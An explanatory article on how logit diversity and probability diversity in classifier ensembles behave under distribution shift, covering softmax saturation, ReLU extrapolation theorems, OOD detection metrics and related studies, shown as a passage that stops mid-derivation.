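# Logit diversity and probability diversity as measures of ensemble disagreement under distribution shift

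## What are the two kinds of disagreement in an ensemble?

Logit diversity and probability diversity measure how much the members of an ensemble of classifiers disagree about a single input. Logit diversity is the spread of the members' raw scores, and probability diversity is the spread of the probabilities computed from those scores. Researchers use such measures to estimate how much of a model's uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and to identify inputs unlike anything in the training set. The two measures do not always rise and fall together, even though the probabilities depend only on the scores.

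### From scores to probabilities

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as a photograph or a sentence, and assigns it to one of K classes. A neural network does this in two steps. Its last layer computes one real number per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K, which may be positive or negative and have no fixed range. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

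The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the K results sum to one. With two classes the formula shrinks to

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = z₁ − z₂.

The difference d is the logit margin, which many authors call "the logit" in two-class problems. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95.

### Where the members come from

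An ensemble is a set of M classifiers for the same task. The usual method in deep learning is the deep ensemble of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train each network independently on the full dataset, with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the examples, and recommend five networks by default. The ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of the members' probabilities. Bagging, an older method, trains each member on a random resample of the data that contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and it made the results worse in their experiments.

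Networks trained on the same data can disagree because the training loss has many low points, and the starting weights influence which one the training reaches. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. The weight vectors of two such networks were close to orthogonal, and their predicted labels differed far more than those of two snapshots from a single training run.

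Ensemble members can also come from a Bayesian neural network. The training data yield a probability distribution over the network's weights, called the posterior, and each sample from it is a complete classifier. The exact posterior cannot be computed for deep networks, so practitioners sample from an approximation. In *Logit Disagreement*, for instance, Raina (2025) draws 500 sets of weights per experiment. Fort and colleagues found that samples from several common approximations make predictions close to those of the one trained network around which the approximation was built; the members of a deep ensemble are more varied.

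The amount of disagreement therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the data. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, points out that batch size, learning rate, weight decay and resampling all change disagreement, and that practitioners usually choose these settings without considering diversity.

### Two reasons to be unsure

Interest in disagreement comes from a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels themselves, given the input features. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the right model, which more training data would reduce. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering, and dates its entry into machine learning to 2014.

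Heiss and colleagues describe a model that uses only price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, and more sales records will not change that. This uncertainty is aleatoric, although adding a feature such as location could reduce it. If the records contain hardly any large, cheap houses, the model's forecast for such a house also has epistemic uncertainty, which more records of similar sales would reduce.

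In an ensemble, each member's probabilities give an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between members gives an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues compare the two to a patient who consults several doctors. The doctors may all say that they cannot make a diagnosis, or they may give confident diagnoses that contradict each other. The averaged prediction does not distinguish these cases, because two members that both give a class a probability of 0.5 have the same average as two members that give it 0 and 1. Telling them apart requires a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation or an entropy-based score like mutual information.

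### Measuring the spread

Take a two-class problem and one input x. Member m has margin d_m and gives the first class probability p_m, and a bar marks the average over the M members. The two diversities are then ordinary standard deviations:

logit diversity = √( (1/M) Σ (d_m − d̄)² )

probability diversity = √( (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)² )

Neither formula needs the true label, so both can be computed on new inputs. Some authors divide by M − 1 instead of M, which noticeably changes the values for very small ensembles but does not change how inputs rank by disagreement within a fixed ensemble.

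Suppose the ensemble has two members, A and B, with the logits in the first two rows below.

| Member | Logits | Margin | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | 4, 1 | 3 | 0.953 |
| B, with 10 added to both logits | 14, 11 | 3 | 0.953 |

The margins 1 and 3 are each one unit from their mean, so the logit diversity is 1. The probabilities are each about 0.111 from their mean of 0.842, so the probability diversity is about 0.111. The members predict the same class with different confidence.

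The last row of the table shows why the definition uses margins. Adding the same constant c to all of a member's logits multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(c), above and below the fraction line, and the factor cancels:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) exp(z_k) / (exp(c) Σ exp(z_j)) = p_k

The shift raises member B's raw first-class logit from 4 to 14, while the other member's stays at 2. The standard deviation of these logits therefore rises from 1 to 6, even though each member's prediction is exactly the same as before.

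One remedy is to compare margins, as above. The other is to centre the logits by subtracting from each member's logits their mean over the classes. Centring turns A's logits into 0.5 and −0.5, and B's into 1.5 and −1.5, with or without the added 10. The standard deviation of the first centred logit is 0.5, half that of the margins, because with two classes a centred logit is half a margin. Comparisons between ensembles must therefore use the same convention. With more than two classes, each centred logit, or each pair of classes, has its own standard deviation, and a single figure requires a rule for combining them, such as an average.

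The same ambiguity appears when one recovers logits from probabilities. Heiss and colleagues need logits even for models that output only probabilities, such as decision trees, so they take logarithms. They note that log p_k plus any constant would work equally well, provided the constant is the same for every class, though it may differ between members and between inputs. They prove that their calibrated predictions do not depend on the constants chosen. By contrast, Raina compares the members' raw logits for the predicted class, after replacing negative values with a tiny positive number, and the resulting scores do change when a constant is added. What the literature calls logit disagreement is therefore not always logit diversity in the sense used here.

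### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Under distribution shift, the inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. An input from this different distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, gives the example of a photograph of a car shown to a classifier of animals, which has no correct answer available. The paper distinguishes this semantic shift, where the class is new, from covariate shift, where only the appearance changes. It counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because the class is the same. Other authors use the term OOD more loosely. For example, the synthetic two-class problems of Heiss and colleagues have no new class, and an OOD input is one that lies far from the training data.

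An OOD detector flags an input x as unfamiliar when its score S(x) is at least a threshold λ. Either kind of diversity can serve as the score. To test a detector, researchers mix held-out inputs from the original task with inputs from another dataset, such as pictures of house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles, and check how well the score separates the two. This test is now a common substitute for checking epistemic uncertainty directly. As Paplhám and colleagues explain, a direct check would require the true label probabilities at each input, which ordinary datasets with one label per example do not contain.

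The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags against the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.5. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare logit diversity with probability diversity even though they have different scales.

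FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, describes a single threshold, and its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive. Paplhám and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) also computes this second quantity, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of the in-distribution scores.

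Knowing which class an author calls positive does not always tell the reader which class the 95% threshold refers to. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD inputs positive but sets the threshold where 95% of the in-distribution data are correctly classified. Raina, who remarks on the disagreement in the literature, also treats OOD inputs as positive. He reports the false-negative rate at a 95% true-negative rate (FNR95), which is comparable to FPR95 under the opposite convention. In one of his experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits has to detect pictures of clothing. With the entropy of the averaged prediction as the score, the AUROC is 98.77% and the FNR95 is 5.96%, which means that about 6% of the clothing pictures pass as digits at a threshold that accepts 95% of the digits.

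The choice of positive class can change FPR95 a great deal. Suppose a score places 90% of the OOD inputs above every in-distribution input, and the other 10% have the same score distribution as the in-distribution inputs. A detector that accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs also accepts 95% of that 10%, so FPR95 is 9.5%. A detector that flags 95% of the OOD inputs must flag half of that 10%, and therefore half of the in-distribution inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is 0.95 under both conventions, as long as one also reverses the sign of the score when swapping the classes.

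### The puzzle

In February 2026, Heiss and colleagues published plots of neural-network ensembles, trained on synthetic data, in which the members' logits spread further apart as the input moves away from the training data, while their probabilities draw closer together. Without strong prior knowledge about how a pattern continues, one would expect epistemic uncertainty to grow with distance from the data, as logit diversity does here. For the same ensemble, a detector that used logit diversity as its score would rank the more distant inputs as more suspicious, while one that used probability diversity would rank them as more familiar. The probabilities are just the softmax of the logits, so an explanation has to start with the softmax.

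## Why can logits spread apart while probabilities draw together?

The softmax compresses differences between members' logits, and compresses them more when the members are more confident. In many networks, both the logits and the gaps between members' logits grow roughly in proportion to the input's distance from the training data. Confidence grows too, and the resulting compression is exponential, so it outweighs the growth in the gaps when members are confident of the same class, and their probabilities become nearly identical. If members are confident of different classes, their probabilities stay far apart however far the input moves.

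### How strongly the softmax compresses

With two classes, the probability of the first class depends only on the margin d, and its slope has a simple form:

dp/dd = p(1 − p)

The curve is steepest at a margin of 0, where its slope is 0.25. The slope falls to 0.105 at a margin of 2, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. This flattening is called softmax saturation. For large margins, the slope is close to exp(−|d|), so each further unit of margin divides it by about 2.7.

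The slope gives a quick estimate of probability diversity, known in statistics as the delta method. One replaces the curve by its tangent at the members' mean margin d̄, where the probability is p:

p_m ≈ p + p(1 − p)(d_m − d̄)

The first term is the same for every member and adds no spread, so

probability diversity ≈ p(1 − p) × logit diversity.

For two members with margins 1 and 3, like A and B earlier, the estimate is 0.105 × 1 = 0.105, and the exact value is 0.111. The network determines which factor changes faster along a path away from the data, and so whether probability diversity rises or falls.

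### Why the logits grow in straight lines

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a tiny network with one input x and two such units, whose margin is

d(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 1.5 max(0, x − 2).

Between 0 and 2 only the first unit is active, and the margin is 2x. Beyond 2 both units are active, and the margin is 2x − 1.5(x − 2) = 0.5x + 3. No unit switches on or off after that, so the margin stays on this line for all larger x.

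Larger networks behave the same way. As long as no unit switches, every layer is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and a chain of affine maps is also affine. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat borders, and within each region its logits are Vx + c for some matrix V and vector c. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) notes that convolutions, residual connections, and average and max pooling all preserve this property, and proves that any ray from the origin eventually stays in a single region. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it, and because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter its last one.

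At a large enough distance r along a ray, member m therefore has the margin

d_m(r) = a_m r + b_m,

with its own slope a_m and intercept b_m. The variance of the margins over the members is

Var(d) = r² Var(a) + 2r Cov(a, b) + Var(b).

If the slopes differ at all, the first term eventually dominates, and logit diversity grows like r times the standard deviation of the slopes. It may fall first if members with steeper slopes start lower, because their lines then cross the others before diverging. If all the slopes are equal, logit diversity stays constant.

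The argument from finitely many regions doesn't show how far away the last region begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied this question for networks that predict a number instead of a class. They trained ReLU networks on nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions along rays outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variance in every case, and the pattern held across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They also proved that, for two-layer networks, the local slope at distance r differs from its final value by an error of order 1/r. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, infinitesimally small training steps and a squared loss, none of which describes an ordinary classifier. Still, the experiments suggest that the straight lines can begin close to the data.

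### A five-member example

Suppose five members have slopes of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 along a ray, and all the intercepts are zero. At r = 5, their margins are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The standard deviation of the slopes is 0.283, so logit diversity is 0.283r. The last column of the table gives the delta-method estimate.

| Distance r | Mean probability of class 1 | Logit diversity | Probability diversity | Estimate from p(1 − p) |
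|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.28 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.57 | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 1.41 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.83 | 0.00096 | 0.00013 |

Logit diversity grows tenfold between the first row and the last, while probability diversity falls to less than a fiftieth of its initial value. It rises at first, because near r = 0 all five members give a probability close to 0.5, where the softmax is steepest, and the growing gaps between their logits pull the probabilities apart. It peaks at about 0.064 near r = 1.6 and then falls. A detector that used probability diversity as a score would rank an input at r = 2 as more suspicious than one at r = 1, and both as more suspicious than one at r = 5.

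The delta method is accurate at r = 1 but gives a value far too low at r = 10. There it uses the softmax's derivative at the mean margin of 10, but the member with the smallest slope a_m has a margin of only 6 and is much less saturated. When the margins are large and positive, 1 − p_m is close to exp(−a_m r), so this member soon accounts for nearly all the remaining spread. With five members, probability diversity then approaches 0.4 exp(−0.6r), which is 0.00099 at r = 10. It still decays exponentially, but at a rate set by the least confident member rather than the average one.

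Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, where the entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p_k ln p_k. In the example, it also rises and then falls as r increases, from 0.008 at r = 1 to 0.017 at r = 2, then down to 0.009 at r = 5 and 0.0007 at r = 10.

Heiss and colleagues explain the effect with an ensemble of logistic regressions, whose logits are linear everywhere. If the slopes differ even slightly, the disagreement between the logits grows linearly while both kinds of estimated uncertainty vanish. They attribute the similar curves in their neural network plots to the same tendency to continue local trends.

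### When the members disagree about the class

All five slopes in the example are positive. If the first is −0.6 instead of 0.6, that member becomes ever more confident of class 2 as r grows. Logit diversity is then 0.71r, which again grows without limit. Probability diversity is 0.16 at r = 1, 0.27 at r = 2, 0.38 at r = 5 and 0.40 at r = 10. It does not fall back towards zero, because the softmax pushes the probability of class 1 towards 1 for four members and towards 0 for the other.

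The limit depends only on the vote share q, the fraction of members whose most probable class is class 1. Once every member is fully saturated, a share q of the probabilities equals 1 and the rest equal 0. Their variance is q(1 − q), here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the square root of that is 0.4. Each member's own entropy has gone to zero, so mutual information equals the entropy of the vote itself:

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

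For q = 0.8 this is 0.50, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for an even split. The limit doesn't depend on how steep the slopes are. With five members whose slopes are all non-zero, probability diversity can only end at 0, 0.40 or 0.49, because the minority can only have zero, one or two members.

Probability diversity therefore vanishes far from the data only if the members agree on the class. Heiss and colleagues describe the condition in terms of speed: probability diversity can fall if logit diversity does not grow fast enough. On a straight-line path the mean margin and the logit diversity both grow in proportion to r, so the relevant comparison is between the mean slope and the spread of the slopes. A spread that is large relative to the mean puts some members on the other side of zero. (This is also why stretching the members' logits away from their mean can reverse the effect.)

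Heiss and colleagues describe two thought experiments that suggest where agreement is likely. In the first, the input is the temperature of an electronic component and the label records whether it failed. The training data run from 10 to 120 °C, and every component above 100 °C failed. A component at 500 °C is far outside the data, but it will almost certainly fail too. Any reasonable member has a positive slope here, so probability diversity vanishes, which matches what an engineer would believe. In the second, one class becomes more common as inputs move in some direction v, but there is no such trend in a direction u at right angles to v. Heiss and colleagues think estimated epistemic uncertainty should be higher far out along u than along v. Because the data show no trend along u, the members may well have slopes of both signs there, which would produce that ordering. However, Heiss and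 colleagues also want some uncertainty to remain along v, because trends do not always continue. If the members agree on the trend, their probability diversity along v goes to zero in the limit.

Probability diversity also depends on the number of members. Suppose that the slopes come from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as in the first example, 1 and 0.283. About one slope in 5,000 is then negative, so probability diversity over the whole distribution levels off at about 0.014 instead of going to zero. A sample of five will almost always contain no negative slopes, and a sample of 500, the number Raina uses, contains none nine times out of ten. The negative slopes in the full distribution are one way to understand a result in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, where Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove that a Gaussian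 distribution over the weights fixes overconfidence far from the data. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) contains a similar argument, in which the variance of the logits grows with the square of the distance and the averaged prediction never reaches certainty.

### More than two classes

With K classes, each member has K logits, and far along the ray each logit changes linearly with distance. The probability of the class whose logit has the largest slope goes to 1, even if all the slopes are negative. For example, if a member's three logits have slopes of −1, −2 and −3, the first class's probability goes to 1 because its logit falls most slowly. Only differences between slopes matter, because adding the same amount to all of a member's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged.

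Suppose three members have the following slopes.

| Member | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | Class 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | Class 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Class 2 |

Members A and B rank the losing classes differently, and the gaps between their logits grow without limit, yet both members' probabilities converge to 1 for class 1 and 0 for the others. Probability diversity would vanish without C, which makes the vote shares q_k equal to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The variance of the probability of class k tends to q_k(1 − q_k), and mutual information tends to the entropy of the vote shares, which is 0.64 here, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

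A member saturates sooner when the gap between its two largest logit slopes is wider. In member A the gap is 1, so the probability of the class with the second-largest slope shrinks roughly like exp(−r). In member B the gap is 0.5, so the same shrinkage takes twice the distance. In a problem with many classes, the two largest slopes can be nearly equal, and probability diversity may then keep rising over a long distance before it settles.

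Heiss and colleagues warn against reading too much into these final positions. Far from the data, the members of a ReLU ensemble commonly all give some class a probability near 1. These predictions result from how the networks extrapolate and are no evidence about the labels, even though, taken literally, they mean that the labels contain no randomness.

### What the theorems establish

The central theorem on single networks is that of Hein and colleagues. They take an input x, multiply it by a growing factor α, and look at the network's highest class probability at αx. If no region's matrix V has two identical rows, then for almost every x this probability tends to 1. The proof follows the argument about the steepest logit. In the last region, the logit of class k is α times the product of x with row k of V, plus a constant, and the winner k* has the largest product. Its probability is

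1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(s_k − s_k*) + c_k − c_k*)),

where s_k is that product, c_k is the constant and the sum runs over the other classes. Each s_k − s_k* is negative, so every term of the sum goes to zero. The words "almost every" exclude directions in which two classes tie for the largest product. The authors consider the condition on the rows very weak, and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

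The theorem is about a single model, but one can apply it to each ensemble member. Along almost every ray, each of the M members becomes certain of some class, and the spread of their probabilities approaches a limit set by the share of members predicting each class. The theorem does not determine whether the members predict the same class, so it does not by itself imply that probability diversity vanishes.

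Dividing the logits by a constant temperature T, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not change these limits. It divides every slope by T, so the network still reaches the same confidence, but at inputs farther out.

Hein and colleagues also generated 10,000 images of random noise and scaled each one up until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN), and 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They then trained new networks to be unsure about noise images. These networks still reached 99.9% confidence, but the median factor rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, 49.8 for SVHN and 45.3 for CIFAR-10. It did not change for CIFAR-100.

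A scaled-up image is usually not a valid image, because its pixels exceed the permitted range, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images. When they forced the scaled noise back into the range, the normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the results. But Hein and colleagues had deliberately pushed this noise in a direction of rising confidence. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) instead uses "far" for unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values, and an argument about r going to infinity does not settle what happens with those images.

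### A theorem for ensembles

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the analysis to several members and to measures of disagreement. Their motivation is medical: a hospital's model may meet patients whose records differ from those it learned from. They therefore increase a single feature, such as one laboratory value, and hold the others fixed. They consider four scores:

- the maximum softmax probability
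- the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over the classes
- the entropy of the averaged prediction
- mutual information

They conclude that all four scores converge to fixed values as the feature grows if each member's matrix V in its last region has no zero entries. In the proof, the logits change at a constant rate within the last region while the slope of the softmax falls exponentially, so the gradient of every probability goes to zero. The four scores are functions of the probabilities, so their gradients go to zero too. If the changing feature also has a different slope for each class, a single network's confidence in one class approaches 1, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

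The condition about zero entries concerns raw logits, but margins are the better guide for this problem. Consider a member with the logits x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. No entry of V is zero, and both logits go to infinity as x₁ grows, but the margin is always −x₂. The probabilities therefore stay constant along the ray, yet the gradient does not vanish, because a small change in x₂ still alters them. To get a vanishing gradient, one must also rule out ties between the steepest logits. Convergence along the ray does not need the condition about zero entries. If the logits change linearly along the ray, the probabilities always have a limit, even if some slopes are zero or tied.

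Ulmer and Cinà infer from the theorem that such scores cannot reliably identify OOD inputs, since the level of certainty carries over into regions without data. Convergence alone does not justify that inference. A score that settles at a fixed value does not show how far away an input is, but it can still separate distant inputs from familiar ones if the value is high enough. In the two-class example with one dissenting member, probability diversity settles at 0.40, and most familiar inputs would presumably score far below that. If all the members agree, it settles at zero, and distant inputs score the same as the most familiar ones. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge this gap and leave open how the final value depends on the diversity of the members, though they suspect that it rises as the members disagree more.

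### The half-moons experiment

To illustrate the theorem, Ulmer and Cinà trained classifiers on the half-moons dataset, which consists of two interlocking crescents of artificial points in the plane. They used 500 training points and 250 validation points, with moderate noise. The models included a single network with three hidden layers of 25 units, an ordinary ensemble of such networks, and an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. A fourth model used Monte Carlo dropout, which creates members from one network by switching off random units at each prediction. Ulmer and Cinà then mapped each uncertainty score and the size of its gradient over the plane.

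The maps for the single network, the dropout model and the ordinary ensemble all show open-ended areas of constant confidence that stretch far beyond the crescents. The gradient is close to zero in most places away from the data, as the theorem predicts.

It stays large in strips along the decision boundaries, where the two classes are equally probable. On a path that follows a boundary exactly, the margin stays at zero and the softmax never saturates. The theorem covers only movement parallel to an axis, and such a path eventually leaves a strip that runs at an angle to that axis. If a boundary runs parallel to an axis, the theorem's assumptions fail. For the single network in their opening illustration, Ulmer and Cinà found that V contained a zero entry at about 6.3% of the plotted points, all in one region in a corner of the plot.

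Each member of an ensemble has its own boundaries, so the strips around them can overlap and form a wider zone in which the scores keep changing. Two members favour different classes in the region between their boundaries. This region can widen with distance if the boundaries point in different directions, and the members still disagree within it.

The anchored ensemble fits the simple picture least well. Its variance differed across the plane, while the variance of the dropout model and the ordinary ensemble hardly did. In the maps of mutual information, the dropout model has a band of low values that runs from the training data out into empty space. This band is smaller for the ordinary ensemble and almost absent for the anchored one. Ulmer and Cinà attribute the difference to the greater diversity of the anchored members. This is consistent with the role of the vote share, since members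 that extrapolate towards different classes keep mutual information high at any distance from the data. However, Ulmer and Cinà did not report vote shares, and their evidence consists of maps of one artificial dataset with two features.

### Networks whose logits stop growing

Some classifiers have bounded logits rather than logits that grow linearly, so their logit diversity is bounded too. In a network whose last hidden layer uses the tanh function, every unit in that layer stays between −1 and 1, and the logits are bounded because they are weighted sums of those units. Layer normalisation, standard in transformer language models, has the same effect if it comes just before the output layer, because it rescales the activations to a fixed size.

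In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink to zero as the input moves away from stored reference points. Hein and colleagues prove that the probabilities then approach 1/K for each of the K classes. In an ensemble of these networks, logit diversity and probability diversity would both go to zero far from the data, and the only sign of an unfamiliar input would be that every member was unsure.

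Many transformers also replace the ReLU with the GELU, a smooth function that approaches the ReLU for large positive and negative inputs. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether their theorem holds for the GELU. They also leave out categorical features, such as a patient's blood group, which have no scale for r to grow along.

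## Does logit spread really grow away from the training data?

Logit diversity grows without limit as one scales up the input to an ensemble of ReLU networks, if the members' margins have different slopes. This growth is not guaranteed for ordinary images. Single networks tend to produce smaller logit margins on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so logit diversity can rise or fall on unfamiliar images, depending on whether the members' disagreement grows faster than their margins shrink.

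### Three meanings of "far"

The limit theorems of Hein and colleagues and of Ulmer and Cinà concern inputs scaled up without limit, either as a whole or in a single feature such as a laboratory value.

Researchers also use "far" for corrupted images. They blur a familiar image, rotate it, or add noise to it, and use the strength of the corruption as the measure of distance. The class stays the same, so this is covariate shift.

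Pearce and colleagues use the word for whole datasets of unfamiliar images whose pixels stay within the normal range, such as pictures of clothing shown to a digit classifier. They note that checking the range is trivial, so detecting an image with pixels outside it doesn't require an ensemble.

The pixel range also limits how far apart two images can be. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if each lies between 0 and 1, two such photographs can be at most √3072, or about 55, apart. Scaling up a photograph's pixel values soon takes them out of this range, so the straight lines of the previous section may begin only where there are no valid images. Experiments are needed to show how logit spread behaves under corruption or on unfamiliar datasets.

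### Where the spread does grow

In plots by Heiss and colleagues, logit spread grows away from synthetic training data. In a two-class problem with one feature, they draw the inputs from a standard normal distribution, so nearly all of them lie between −3 and 3. The members' logits almost coincide between −2 and 2 and spread apart outside that interval. However, the spread grows too slowly, and the ensemble is still overconfident beyond −7 and 7. Heiss and colleagues also hypothesize that the requirements researchers place on uncertainty in regression, including that it should usually increase away from the data, may suit logit diversity better than they suit epistemic uncertainty in classification. Their synthetic inputs have only one or two features and no upper limit, so these plots illustrate "far" in the sense of scaling.

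*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) gives a theoretical account. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at x and at x′ with respect to its weights. It measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, so one can write the trained network's output as a formula.

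For networks trained to convergence with a squared loss, the formula is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)), where Q(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

Here f₀ is the network before training, X the training inputs and Y their targets. Training adds a correction that removes the initial error at every training input, and Q(x) determines how much of each correction carries over to x. Members differ because each starts from a different random f₀. In the limit of infinite width, their variance at x is

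V(x) = K(x, x) + Q(x) K(X, X) Q(x)ᵀ − 2 Q(x) K(X, x),

where K(x, x′) is the covariance of the untrained outputs at x and x′. The variance is zero at every training input, because all members fit its target exactly.

A linear model with two features shows what the formula implies about distance. Let the output be w₁a + w₂b for an input (a, b), let both weights start as independent standard normal numbers, and let the only training input be (1, 0). Then K and Θ are both the ordinary dot product, Q(x) is a, and

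V = (a² + b²) + a² − 2a² = b².

Training fixes w₁ and leaves w₂ at its random starting value. The members therefore give the same output at (100, 0), which is 99 units from the training input. But at (1, 5), which is only 5 units away, their outputs have a standard deviation of 5. Distance increases the spread only in directions that the training data do not constrain. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training, would eventually remove the spread in those directions too, because the training data have no effect on w₂.

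The same formula gives linear growth for infinitely wide ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying x by α multiplies K(x, x) by α² and both K(X, x) and Q(x) by α. Every term of V therefore scales by α², and the standard deviation scales by α. This agrees with the slope argument for finite networks.

In networks of finite width, the gradients at the start of training are also random, so each member has a slightly different kernel. Kobayashi and colleagues separate the variance due to the random initial function from the variance due to the random kernel, and add terms for their interaction. The terms involving kernel noise shrink in inverse proportion to the width. This rate held in ensembles of 100 models, trained on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

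To see where each part of the variance is large, they trained 300 networks on a star-shaped set of points in the plane. Each network had one hidden layer of 512 ReLUs and was trained in the linearised form that the theory describes. The part of the variance from the initial function varied with distance to the training points, and the part from the kernel varied with the angle to them. The contour levels on the maps reach 0.108 for the initial function and 0.027 for the kernel, so distance mattered more in this example. But the maps extend only about half a unit from the centre in each direction, and the task was regression.

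Kobayashi and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with a squared loss and used the variance of the members' outputs as an OOD score. These networks have no softmax, so their outputs serve as logits. The AUROC was 0.884 for photographs of scenes (LSUN) but only 0.557 for house numbers (SVHN). In a variant, all members shared the same starting weights, and each had the output of a different untrained network added to its own. The AUROC for house numbers then fell to 0.455, so a house number had less spread than a CIFAR-10 image more often than not. The networks classified only about 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a squared loss may produce different outputs from the usual cross-entropy loss. Still, the results show that raw outputs do not always spread apart on unfamiliar images.

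### Why unfamiliar images can shrink the logits

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become more unusual. The constant is usually close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For an ordinary classifier, that is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes every probability drifts towards 0.1.

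They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on shifted versions, such as sketches of ImageNet objects or product reviews by different customers. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the training inputs from the test inputs. Its average confidence was 0.5 when the two were indistinguishable and 1 when it could separate them perfectly. As this score rose, the predictions of both convolutional networks and transformers came closer to the constant.

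Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the features, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They rotated MNIST digits, added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and measured the features after each layer multiplied them by its weights. In the later layers, these products shrank as the corruption increased. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to a few directions, and the features of corrupted images lay less within those directions than the features of familiar images did. When the features are smaller, the network's biases (its constant terms) account for more of the output. When they set the features of a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the class frequencies. They found the same pattern in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

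Pearce and colleagues had earlier reported smaller final-layer features on unfamiliar datasets. They describe a deep network as a filter whose last layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes. Images of other things seldom contain those features in the usual combinations. Even so, a single network's confidence sometimes doesn't distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Overlap between an unfamiliar image's final-layer features and those of a training class explained this more than extrapolation did. If the same overlap occurs in every ensemble member, each member produces ordinary logits, and their spread should be ordinary too, though this is an inference because Pearce and colleagues studied single networks.

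These results seem to contradict the theorems on scaling, but the two are compatible. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every unit and therefore the output. The output for an image x thus has two factors:

f(x) = ‖x‖ × f(x / ‖x‖),

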